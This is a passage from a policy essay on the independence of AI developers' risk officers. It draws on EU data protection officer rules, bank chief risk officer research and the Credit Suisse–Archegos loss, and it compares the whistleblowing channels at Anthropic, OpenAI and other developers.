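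Sharing the decision with the chief executive doesn't solve the problem either. FC had only one vote on the works council but was still too closely tied to its decisions to review them. The Belgian chamber also held that a DPO should not be jointly responsible for a final decision, and a joint signature makes the RSO jointly responsible.

The RSO's other job might fail the test before anyone looked at the signature. The European guidelines on DPOs, which the Belgian chamber quotes, name chief executives, chief operating officers and heads of IT among the managers likely to have a conflict. A chief science officer who influences which models the company trains would be hard to distinguish from them. (Banking supervisors have a comparable rule against dual-hatting by chief risk officers.)

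In the invented case, the DPO test would have allowed the officer to advise in March that the monitoring system was adequate and to check in August whether it worked, but not to give the June approval. Without that approval, the officer would have had less to defend in August, but they would still have had the March memo. The GDPR does not fully solve this problem. European law allows a DPO to sometimes judge their own advice because someone who distrusts the DPO's conclusion can take the matter to a regulator who had no part in it.

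### How far the comparison holds

That regulator is the largest difference between the two posts. A DPO can turn to it if management ignores the law, and managers know this. Most AI risk officers hold a post that their company created. MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that Telenor ended its DPO arrangement after receiving notice of the regulator's findings. The regulator still ordered Telenor to assess whether the law required it to have a DPO. A developer whose risk officer exists only under its own policy could abolish the post by revising the policy.

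The DPO also protects rights that belong to people outside the company. If a retailer misuses a customer's address, the customer has a legal claim regardless of the retailer's internal policy. A risk officer mainly applies a safety framework that the developer wrote and can rewrite, on behalf of people who may not know they are at risk. This makes the officer's independence more important, since fewer outsiders can notice a bad judgement. It also makes independence harder to define, because the officer may help write the framework and then monitor whether the company meets it.

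A regulator can often deal with unlawful data processing after it starts, by ordering the company to stop and delete the data. But a developer cannot retrieve a model's weights after publishing them, and a pathogen built with a model's help would be even harder to recall. For severe AI risks, someone therefore needs the power to block a release beforehand. The GDPR leaves that power with the organisation's managers, who have the strongest commercial reasons to go ahead. A developer that copied the DPO rule and changed nothing else would have an officer with fewer conflicts of interest but no control over releases.

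So the DPO rule works well for deciding what an officer who monitors AI risk should not also do, but it is a poor guide to who should approve a release instead.

### An officer who is easy to ignore

Critics of a purely advisory post can point to Telenor, where the DPO spent more than a year without access to senior management, and to Proximus, whose standard form for investigating leaks did not routinely record the DPO's advice until shortly before the case. Both companies had lawyers, large budgets and a legal duty to involve their DPO. A developer hurrying to release a model would have less reason to consult an adviser.

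The GDPR gives the DPO the right to advise and be heard, but not the power to decide. Management must consult the DPO early and may not tell the DPO what to conclude, and the DPO can take a disagreement to top management. According to Partene, the European guidelines add that the DPO should be able to put a dissenting opinion to both top management and whoever makes the decision. A manager may then reject the advice but can't later claim never to have received it.

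That protection is real but slow. The inspection of Telenor lasted about four years, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. The protection also depends on the regulator, because a written objection worries a manager much more if an outsider who can impose fines may one day read it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the closest to the DPO's position among the arrangements developers have published, because it makes recommendations and others decide. But no regulator backs it, so its influence depends heavily on whether the company's directors read its advice before a release.

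Under the European rule, a DPO has no approvals of their own to defend but is easier to ignore than an officer who signs releases. That tradeoff is reasonable for a company overseen by a regulator. A developer with no regulator would need another way to give the officer's objections force, such as sending them directly to directors who can stop the release.

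## What bank research says about whom a risk officer should report to

Since the mid-2010s, the largest American banks have had to give their chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who heads risk management, a direct line to the directors. Banks have organised the post in different ways, so researchers can compare the results, which nobody can yet do with AI developers. The most relevant finding, which rests on thirteen banks, is that banks did better in the 2008 financial crisis if the CRO reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

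### What a chief risk officer does

Banks earn money by taking risks, and a chief risk officer (CRO) tries to keep those risks within limits. Suppose a bank decides never to risk losing more than $50 million on any one hedge fund. The CRO's staff work out that limit and check whether the traders keep to it. If the possible loss reaches $70 million, the traders must reduce it or ask for an exception.

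A chief risk officer (CRO) does some advising, some approving and some enforcing. The CRO advises the board on how much risk the bank can bear. Setting a limit is a kind of advance approval, since a trader who stays under it needs no signature. Checking for breaches and having traders correct them is enforcement. CROs also review a fair amount of their own work, because a limit that turns out to be too high is partly their own mistake.

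Bank regulators accept having one person oversee both how risks are managed and whether limits are followed. The US Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (eCFR, 2014) makes the chief risk officer (CRO) responsible for overseeing the bank's risk limits, monitoring compliance with them, and managing risks within them. The CRO must also resolve weaknesses in risk management promptly. A European data protection regulator would probably object to one person holding some of these duties. Bank regulators worry more about what other jobs the CRO holds and whom the CRO answers to.

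### The rules on the post

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for banks. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) call for a chief risk officer (CRO) who is independent of the businesses that take the risks and does not manage a business line or anything else that brings in revenue. They also say that the chief operating officer, the finance chief, the head of audit or another senior manager should not, in principle, also be the CRO. They make an exception for banks too small to fill both posts, as long as the two jobs are compatible and the bank keeps its checks and balances.

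The committee leaves the formal reporting line to each bank, but the CRO must have direct access to the board or its risk committee and should be able to meet the directors without executives present. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, adds that the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal. A bank that removes its CRO should also announce it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. This rule is easy to follow and useful, because a risk officer's sudden departure is one of the few signs of trouble that an outsider can see.

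Unlike the Basel principles, which are guidance, the Federal Reserve's rule is binding on American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It requires the chief risk officer (CRO) to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee must meet at least quarterly and receive regular reports from the CRO. Its chair must be an outside director who has not worked for the bank in the previous three years and is not a close relative of a recent executive. The bank must also pay the CRO in a way consistent with an objective assessment of its risks.

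Each reporting line makes up for a weakness in the other. A CRO who works with the chief executive every week hears about plans early and can get people and money moved. When the chief executive won't listen, the CRO can go to the committee. The arrangement is weakest when the two superiors disagree, since the rule does not specify which of them prevails or who can dismiss the CRO. According to eCFR, the CRO of a foreign bank's American business reports to a US risk committee and to the bank's global CRO instead of a chief executive.

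As of July 2026, the Basel Committee still listed its principles as current, and the Federal Reserve's provisions on the CRO had not changed since 2019. In December 2025 another American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the asset threshold for its risk governance guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). The proposal would exempt all but the largest banks from those guidelines, but it would not change the Federal Reserve's double reporting line.

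### Thirteen banks in the 2008 crisis

The main evidence on reporting lines comes from Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They recorded how American banks had organised risk management at the end of 2006 and how those banks performed from July 2007 to December 2008. About one in eight of the 372 banks in the full sample had a chief risk officer (CRO) on the executive board. Smaller banks rarely published the CRO's reporting line, so the analysis of reporting lines covers only 85 large banks.

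The researchers measured performance in two main ways. The first was the return to someone who bought the bank's shares at the start of the crisis and held them for the full 18 months. The 85 banks averaged a loss of 26% on this measure. The second was return on equity, which here means the bank's total profit for 2007 and 2008 divided by the shareholders' capital at the end of 2006.

In seven of the 85 banks the CRO reported directly to the board, and in six to the chief executive. The other 72 either had no CRO or had one who reported to someone else. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief. The table compares each of these two groups, the seven and the six, with the rest, after allowing for size, capital, type of business and other differences. The ranges come from different versions of the calculation.

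| Whom the CRO reported to | Banks | Share return, compared with the rest | Return on equity, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points higher | 7 to 10 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 percentage points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

The reporting line alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. If it did, having the CRO report to the board instead of the chief executive would have saved investors at least half of what they had put in. Some of the gap must reflect other differences among these thirteen banks, or luck, since one collapse among six banks has a large effect on their average.

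Aebi and colleagues explain the result by a difference in aims. A chief executive wants sales, assets and profits to grow, while a CRO wants to restrain the risks the bank takes to achieve this. If the CRO works for the chief executive, growth tends to take priority. They conclude that the two should hold equal rank and ideally both report to the board. One author, Sabato, worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland and so had a professional interest in raising the rank of risk managers.

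Titles and committees did not help much by themselves. Banks with a CRO on the executive board did no better than others. Banks with a separate risk committee did worse, unless the committee met often. By the study's estimates, having a committee lowered a bank's share return by about 31 points and each yearly meeting raised it by about 5, so a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the loss. The average committee met four times. I would not use these numbers to set a meeting schedule, but they suggest that a committee that rarely meets offers little protection.

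### What the discussant doubted

The economist Karolin Kirschenmann commented on the study at a Helsinki conference shortly before its publication, in slides also titled *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Kirschenmann, 2011). She asked whether the way a bank organises risk management affects how much risk it takes, or the other way round. A cautious board might insist on hearing from the CRO and also refuse to buy risky mortgage securities. Such a bank would do well in a crisis even if the CRO told the directors nothing useful.

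Kirschenmann also doubted that the study's other variables captured how risky each bank's business was. If they did not, some of the differences in risk attributed to the reporting line might have had other causes. She also wanted to know how large the effects were in economic terms, which matters for policy.

The published article partly answers her. It compares banks with and without a CRO on the executive board, and it measures governance before the crisis, so the crisis losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. But Aebi and colleagues concede that some unmeasured trait could explain both, and that they found no statistical method to rule this out. Their sample of 85 banks was also small for 16 explanatory variables.

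The study has two further limits as a guide for AI developers. It reports no separate result for a CRO who answered to both the board and the chief executive, so it does not test the dual reporting that the Federal Reserve now requires. It also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some calculations did worse. The researchers suspect that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. Reporting directly to the board is of limited use if the directors want the risk as much as the chief executive does.

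### Stronger risk managers and smaller bad days

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the CRO's power more broadly by scoring large American bank holding companies on a Risk Management Index. The index covers the CRO's standing, such as whether the CRO is a senior executive and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's, and signs that the risk committee is active and experienced. It combines these measures statistically into one score, giving most weight to those that tend to occur together.

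Aebi and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the paper, which covered 74 companies. They report that companies with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's default). During the crisis, these companies had fewer bad loans and a better return for the risk they took.

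The published study also tracked companies' tail risk, the size of rare large losses, from 1995 to 2010. The researchers measured it as a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A company with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next.

Reverse causation could distort this finding in either direction. Strong risk management would look dangerous if banks hired powerful CROs because they were already in trouble. It would look more effective than it is if a bank with a careful culture gave its CRO power but would have avoided large losses anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by using the previous year's score and comparing each company with itself over time, which rules out an unchanging culture as the explanation. But a change in culture could still explain the result. If a nervous new chief executive promotes the CRO and sells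 the risky assets in the same year, the score will rise and the losses will shrink, even if the CRO had little to do with it.

The index also cannot isolate the effect of the reporting line. It shows that power, pay and an active committee together are associated with smaller losses, but a developer that copied only one of these would be guessing about its effect.

### Banks that hired a risk officer and took more risk

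Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They studied 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010, when many banks created the post of CRO to satisfy regulators. Banks that appointed a CRO went on to hold more of the newer and riskier kinds of derivatives.

The three sociologists give two explanations. First, many CROs saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, not necessarily reducing it. They believed they could measure and manage the new products, so they encouraged their use. Second, having a CRO made other people less careful. Traders and chief executives who had once worried about a position could now assume that watching the risks was someone else's job. The researchers compare this to moral licensing, which may also have led the coin-jar advisers to exaggerate more after disclosing their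 interest.

This is a serious problem for the idea that appointing someone to be in charge of safety makes a company safer. An engineer who knows that a risk officer will review the monitoring system may test it less thoroughly. The officer, who has 200 test results and no time to rerun the tests, may assume that the engineer was thorough.

The study has its own weaknesses. A bank that plans to trade more complicated derivatives has good reason to hire a CRO first, so the plan may have caused the appointment. Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, so larger holdings don't necessarily lead to larger losses. And a bank can appoint a CRO without giving that person any power.

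That last point may reconcile some of the findings, because Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when the post existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli studied how strong it was. A weak CRO might be worse than none, because colleagues relax and nobody restrains them. This fits the other study's finding that a CRO's seat on the executive board made no difference. But no one has shown that the CRO's power explains why banks with strong risk management traded fewer derivatives in Ellul and Yerramilli's study, while banks that hired a CRO held more in Pernell and colleagues' study.

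### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In 2020 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse put risk management and compliance under one executive, Lara Warner, as chief risk and compliance officer. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, failed to pay what it owed. Warner left in April, and the bank split the two functions again.

Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate the loss. *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents the law firm's findings, which followed more than 80 interviews and do not simply attribute the loss to the merger.

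Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager who had settled insider trading allegations in 2012. It bet on share prices through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it did not own. Clients put down a deposit, called margin, to cover losses they cannot pay. In 2019 Archegos persuaded the bank to cut its margin on new swaps from about 20% of the position to 7.5%. The margin also stayed fixed in dollars for the life of the swap. If a $100 million position doubled in value, the $7.5 million margin would cover less than 4% of it, and a 10% fall would then cost $20 million.

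The bank had two groups to watch for this. One was a risk unit inside the business that dealt with Archegos. When its head died in February 2020, managers replaced him with a salesman who had looked after Archegos for years and had never worked in risk. He remained Archegos's main contact while deciding how hard to press it for more margin. The other group was the credit risk department, which was independent of the business and set limits on how much the bank could lose.

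Those limits worked in that everyone could see Archegos breaking them. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) reports that in August 2020 the bank calculated its potential exposure to Archegos at $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. The credit analyst responsible for Archegos and his supervisor raised concerns, but their seniors did not back them with any urgency and accepted promises of improvement without deadlines. In February 2021 the department raised the limit to $50 million while downgrading Archegos's credit rating.

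A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again on 8 March 2021. By then Archegos's positions were worth $21 billion, four times those of the next largest client. Applying the terms Archegos already had for ordinary share trading would have required about $3 billion more margin. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks made no progress, but the bank never collected it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos, because the shares it had bet on had risen and its contracts entitled it to the money. Those shares began to collapse on 22 March.

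The investment bank's chief executive and the group's CRO heard about the danger on the evening of 24 March. Neither could recall hearing of Archegos before. Thomas Gottstein, the group's chief executive, also told reporters, "I was not even aware of the existence of Archegos," according to Fortune (2021).

### Whether the merger was to blame

In its key observations, Paul, Weiss blamed a business that chased short-term profit, senior managers who ignored or did not understand the warnings, and a risk department that failed to challenge them. It did not name the merger among the causes. It wrote that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". It found no fraud and did not think the bank lacked the right committees and controls.

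The Swiss regulator, FINMA, reached a similar view of the bank's wider decline, which ended when its rival UBS took it over in 2023. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) mentions that the bank merged risk and compliance and later separated them, but does not list the merger among the main reasons for the bank's failure. The reasons it lists include serious weaknesses in risk management, strategies that the bank never carried through, repeated scandals and high bonuses in bad years.

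The dates also count against it. The bank cut Archegos's margin in 2019, before the merger. Its compliance staff had questioned Hwang's record in 2015 and 2018, when compliance was separate from risk, and both reviews ended in approval after little scrutiny. The bank split the functions again in April 2021, which shows that it no longer wanted them combined, but a company that has just lost $5.5 billion will make many changes, including some unrelated to the cause of the loss.

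Merging two departments under one executive can still do harm without being listed among the causes, because the executive has less time for each and the bank loses a second senior person who might have objected. The investigators did criticise this kind of overlap at lower levels. One person was CRO of both the investment bank and the British companies that held the Archegos trades, so the bank had one reviewer where it could have had two. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that the bank's finance chief was also chief executive of those British companies. The two joint heads of the business each thought the other was responsible for clients like Archegos, and both had other large jobs. By July 2021 the bank was reviewing all cases in which one person held two posts.

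Staffing probably mattered more. According to Credit Suisse's report, the risk department had 94 managing directors in 2019, and 37 of them had left by the end of March 2021, most involuntarily. The bank replaced them mainly by promoting junior staff. The analyst in the business's own risk unit covered about 100 clients, up from 15 or 20 in his previous job.

Research on reporting lines covers whom the CRO answers to, but in this case the bad news never reached the CRO. A weekly line to the board would not have changed what she knew about the client, whom she could not recall hearing of. Communication failed lower down, between a worried analyst and managers who did not want to upset a profitable client. At an AI developer, the equivalent is the line from a tester to the risk officer. The officer may need a rule that staff automatically report certain facts upward, such as any safeguard that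 has missed its target for more than a month.

Credit Suisse also seems to fit the pattern Pernell and colleagues describe. The traders did no credit checks of their own because they left risk to the risk unit. The committee's discussions gave those present what the investigators called "false comfort" that someone was dealing with Archegos.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

At the British bank HBOS, a warning did reach the directors. Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, told them in 2004 that the bank's sales culture had outrun its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him and appointed a sales executive to head risk. HBOS needed a rescue four years later. When Moore described these events to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator.

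Moore's story is weaker evidence than campaigners sometimes suggest. HBOS denied that it had dismissed him for his warnings, and a review by KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, supported the bank. The largest losses came from lending to companies, whereas Moore had worried mainly about how the bank sold products to the public. Still, his access to the board did not protect him, because the chief executive could remove him. The later Basel principle that the board should approve a chief risk officer's dismissal addresses this problem, but it would have helped Moore only if the directors had been willing to refuse.

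### A chief science officer who is also RSO

Jared Kaplan, the last publicly named holder of Anthropic's RSO post, is also its chief science officer. Under the Basel principles, a bank could not normally let one person hold two such posts.

The clearest objection is the ban on dual-hatting, which covers any senior manager. The ban on running a revenue-generating business is a closer call. A chief science officer's job seems closer to running a bank's trading desk than to writing reports about the economy, because a developer's research produces the models that it sells, and an unfavourable finding by the RSO can keep a model off the market. A defender could still compare the job to that of a bank's head of research, since a chief science officer does not sell anything.

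The exception for small banks would not apply either, because it is for institutions that cannot afford two people, and Anthropic's stock market value exceeds a trillion dollars. Anthropic might argue that it is short of people with enough knowledge, which money cannot quickly fix. That was probably true in 2023, but a company that can move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work in a few weeks should be able to spare one senior scientist from running research.

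The bank evidence supports requiring a risk officer to know the work. At Credit Suisse, the salesman who took over the risk unit had to learn the job from junior colleagues. The Federal Reserve requires a CRO to have experience managing risk at large, complex firms. Paul, Weiss added that people from the business can become good risk managers. This suggests that an AI developer can reasonably choose its risk officer from among its leading researchers, but that the person should then give up the research post. They would keep most of their knowledge for at least a few years and would no longer be responsible for making the next model succeed.

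A founder would still have the shares and votes, and a stake of about $20 billion seems unlikely to satisfy a rule that pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. Banks often pay chief risk officers partly in shares, but not on that scale.

The double line would be easier to adopt. The RSO and the chief executive already send their decisions on each Risk Report to the board together. Under the bank rules, the RSO would also meet directors alone and could tell them about a disagreement that a joint document might hide. The board would also have to approve the RSO's dismissal. Neither change requires a new employee, and both would work whether the RSO signs releases or only advises. But they would not deal with self-review. A CRO with perfect access to the directors can still give them a favorable account of a limit the CRO set, and so can an RSO who describes the June approval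 to the board in August.

### What bank losses can show about rarer disasters

Share prices and bad loans are useful to researchers because they are plentiful. Thousands of banks make millions of loans, and some go bad every month, so if a bank changes its risk management, a pattern may appear in the data within a few years. But the August complaint, in which a model gave one person laboratory instructions, involves a kind of harm that may never have happened at full scale.

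The "rare" losses in the bank studies are fairly common. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 5% are twelve or thirteen days, or roughly one a month. A company can learn to reduce its losses on those days without learning anything about a once-in-a-century event. Archegos had been a good client for years and had always paid its margin on time, which the credit department counted in its favour.

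A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a developer has a good reporting line. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe at a developer is 5% a year, and that a better reporting line would halve it to 2.5%. The developer with the worse line has an 86% chance of getting through three years safely (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the one with the better line has a 93% chance, so three safe years wouldn't show which was which. Over ten years, ten such developers would have about five catastrophes with the worse line and two or three with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

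Bank share prices also leave out losses to people who aren't shareholders. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a bank's share price can't fall below zero, even if its failure damages the whole economy. The gap between shareholders' losses and the total harm is wider for an AI developer, since most of the people a misused model might kill would own no shares in the company. A risk officer who did everything shareholders wanted could still accept far too much risk to everyone else.

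Good results in ordinary years can hide poor risk management, which is one advantage of studying the crisis years. Aebi and colleagues found, across their full sample, that banks whose shares had done well in 2005 and 2006 tended to do worse in the crisis, so anyone who judged risk management by results in 2006 would have praised the wrong banks. They also warn that a powerful CRO may reduce profits in good times. A developer's board should expect the same, and should not take a year of fast releases without an accident as a sign that its risk officer is doing well. But the crisis was a single event that hit all the banks at once, and banks that were ready for a collapse in the mortgage market may not be ready for a disaster with a different cause.

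The behaviour that came before the banks' losses does carry over to AI, because it is common enough to count. In October 2020, Credit Suisse's internal auditors reported 180 limit breaches that traders had caused and that were still open, on average for 47 days. Market movements had caused another 824, open for an average of 100 days. An AI developer could similarly record how many safeguards are below standard, for how long, and how often someone solved the problem by lowering the standard. In the invented case, the gap that testers found in March would have been on that list for about three months by the time the officer signed the release.

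## What happens when complaints go to the person who made the decision

In the invented case, a colleague files a complaint in August about the gap in the monitoring system that was still open when the risk officer approved the release in June. A complaint normally goes through six steps: someone receives it, decides what kind of problem it describes (triage), investigates, reaches a finding, orders a remedy and tells the complainant the result. Here, the officer who approved the release controls every step and could stop the complaint at any of them without lying.

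### Where a complaint can stop

When a complaint arrives, the officer can treat it as a question. The officer explains informally why the company accepted the gap, the colleague hears a sensible answer from someone senior, and neither writes anything down. This is often the best outcome, since many complaints come from a misunderstanding, but without a record nobody else can later tell whether this one did.

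At triage, the officer can classify the complaint as a fault in the monitoring system and send it to the engineers. The classification is accurate, and the engineers may fix the fault within two weeks, but nobody then asks whether the officer should have approved the release in June.

If the officer does investigate, they choose how widely to look. They could confirm that the company has closed the one user's account without searching for other users who split up their requests in the same way. They could also delay, and if a new model replaces the old one in November, the complaint will concern a product the company no longer sells.

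The finding may depend on what the framework means by "known methods of misuse". An officer who interprets the framework could decide that a method is known only once someone outside the company has used it, which would make the June approval proper. If the officer upholds the complaint anyway, they can have the filter repaired and leave the other approvals alone. They can then tell the colleague that the company has taken appropriate action, and cite the user's privacy as a reason to say no more.

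The early steps in handling a complaint are the most dangerous because they leave the least evidence. A written dismissal can embarrass the officer later, but if the officer never treats a concern as a complaint, a director or court has no record to read. Handing the case to someone else just before the finding would therefore be too late.

### Anthropic's reporting channel since 2024

In 2024, an Anthropic employee answered outsiders' questions in an online forum about how the company's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy worked. Staff filed reports through an outside company's website, which gave them a random password so they could return to answer questions without giving a name. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who at the time was Sam McCandlish. Anyone who did not trust the RSO could report to the board instead, where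 Daniela Amodei handled reports.

One outsider wanted employees to be able to complain to a director other than Daniela Amodei or her brother Dario, the chief executive, in case a complaint concerned him. The employee conceded that taking such a complaint to his sister might be uncomfortable, and offered to suggest adding another director. Another participant asked whether anyone on the board would consider criticism of the siblings fairly and could act on it. The employee replied that they would happily raise anything with either sibling in person, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would soon appoint most of the board. The employee's confidence may have been justified, but an anonymous line is meant for employees who lack that confidence.

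Anthropic published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives a first reading of it by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns. Reports still went to the RSO, by then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the RSO's behaviour went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Amodei, whom the outsiders had worried about in 2024, was therefore still the alternative to the RSO.

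Anthropic released a revised policy to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. It added ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The table compares the December arrangement with the 2026 one, as Anthropic describes it in version 3.4 of the RSP.

| | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | RSO | The RSO or another recipient; the options must include an executive who is not the RSO's subordinate |
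| Anonymity | Yes, through an outside platform | Yes; staff may also give their names |
| Reports about the RSO's conduct | President | At least one recipient must be a director |
| Updates to the board | RSO reports on substantial cases and overall trends, under the 2025 RSP | Quarterly, on all reports, substantiated or not; promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk |

The quarterly updates are probably the most valuable change, because a Responsible Scaling Officer who dismisses a report can no longer assume that the directors will never hear of it. But Anthropic does not specify in its Responsible Scaling Policy who writes the updates, and a director who reads "one report, unsubstantiated" learns very little. The updates could also omit informal questions, because the promise covers reports. A nervous engineer may prefer to ask a question before filing a report,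 and the officer may prefer not to treat that question as a report.

The choice of recipients helps less than it seems to. Anthropic could satisfy the rule by naming the chief executive as the alternative, since he does not report to the RSO, even though he and the RSO approve Risk Reports together. Naming Daniela Amodei would satisfy the rule about directors. Anthropic may well have chosen someone more independent, but the RSP does not require it to.

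The phrase "conduct of the RSO" is also a problem. The August complaint is about a monitoring system and accuses nobody by name. But a complaint that a release broke the framework is also a complaint about whoever approved the release, and an RSO who receives it may not see it that way. Anthropic could fix this by treating any report about a decision the RSO signed as a report about the RSO.

### OpenAI's two routes

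OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, before any other frontier developer. Reports then went through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called this a major conflict of interest because the same lawyers would have to defend the company. OpenAI's much longer *Raising Concerns Policy*, from January 2026, gives the compliance team the central role.

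OpenAI's new policy has one route for misconduct and another for AI safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. The reporter normally hears back within 30 days. In some cases, such as those involving retaliation, OpenAI may also contact the reporter about a month after the case closes.

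Safety concerns get a lighter review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Compliance and technical experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can conclude that this happened, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not promise to check for conflicts of interest in this process. If the concern is about a release that the Safety Advisory Group recommended, the group could end up reviewing its own advice.

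OpenAI has a reasonable case for the lighter route. Most safety concerns are technical disagreements, and engineers would raise fewer of them if each one set off an investigation of a colleague. But OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, while it treats an *intentional* violation of its AI policies as misconduct. The August complaint would probably take the lighter route because nobody has evidence that the officer broke the framework on purpose, even though an investigation is how a company would find such evidence.

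AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team was of the company's executives. It also found no right of appeal and no direct path to the directors' committee for someone unhappy with the outcome of a complaint.

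### What Google DeepMind and xAI report

Google DeepMind had not released its whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI, although Google's general code of conduct is public. In its answers to the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said its internal policies cover breaches of its safety framework, allow anonymous reports, and protect staff who go to outsiders when internal channels fail.

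The survey also asked how independently each company's whistleblowing function can investigate. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all chose the strongest answer, that it can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. These answers are weak evidence because the companies were assessing themselves. Anthropic's answer also fits poorly with a policy that sent most reports about its safety framework to a founder, although the company may have been describing its other whistleblowing channels. xAI was more candid elsewhere, reporting that its policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. An employee who thought xAI had broken its own risk framework might therefore have had no protected way to report it.

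### OpenAI's exit agreements

The 2024 policy followed a dispute about what OpenAI's staff could say after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

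A month later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they claimed OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for talking to federal regulators and made staff give up any reward for doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic now promise more freedom to speak. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no non-disparagement clauses in such agreements unless the company and a current or former employee have each agreed not to disparage the other. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit what people say in public, but not what they tell the company or a regulator. Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns about the company or from revealing that the clause exists.

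The dispute also matters for internal complaints, because an employee who can credibly go elsewhere gives the officer a reason to take the complaint seriously, much as a successor gave the Argentine loan officers a reason to be accurate.

### What happens to people who complain

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of the subject, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases where an employee's name became public, the employee reported losing the job, quitting under pressure or ending up with significantly different duties.

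Those employees had publicly exposed a fraud and had often given up on internal channels, so the figure overstates the risk of making an ordinary internal report. It is also based on the employees' own accounts. But the study could not include people who saw a fraud and kept quiet because they expected the same treatment.

According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so they only suggest that reporting internally carries a higher risk. If the groups were the same, people who reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. A simple explanation is that an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. American law makes the risk worse because, under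 a Supreme Court ruling that AIWI cites, the retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, do not protect employees who report only internally.

Retaliation is hard to prove even in a public case. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They treat the case as part of a pattern, but two of the three authors work for or with whistleblowers. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern have to guess too.

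Internal channels can work, however. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million internal reports at American public companies, using data from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous platform. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, roughly the gap between a typical company and one with fairly many reports, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years.

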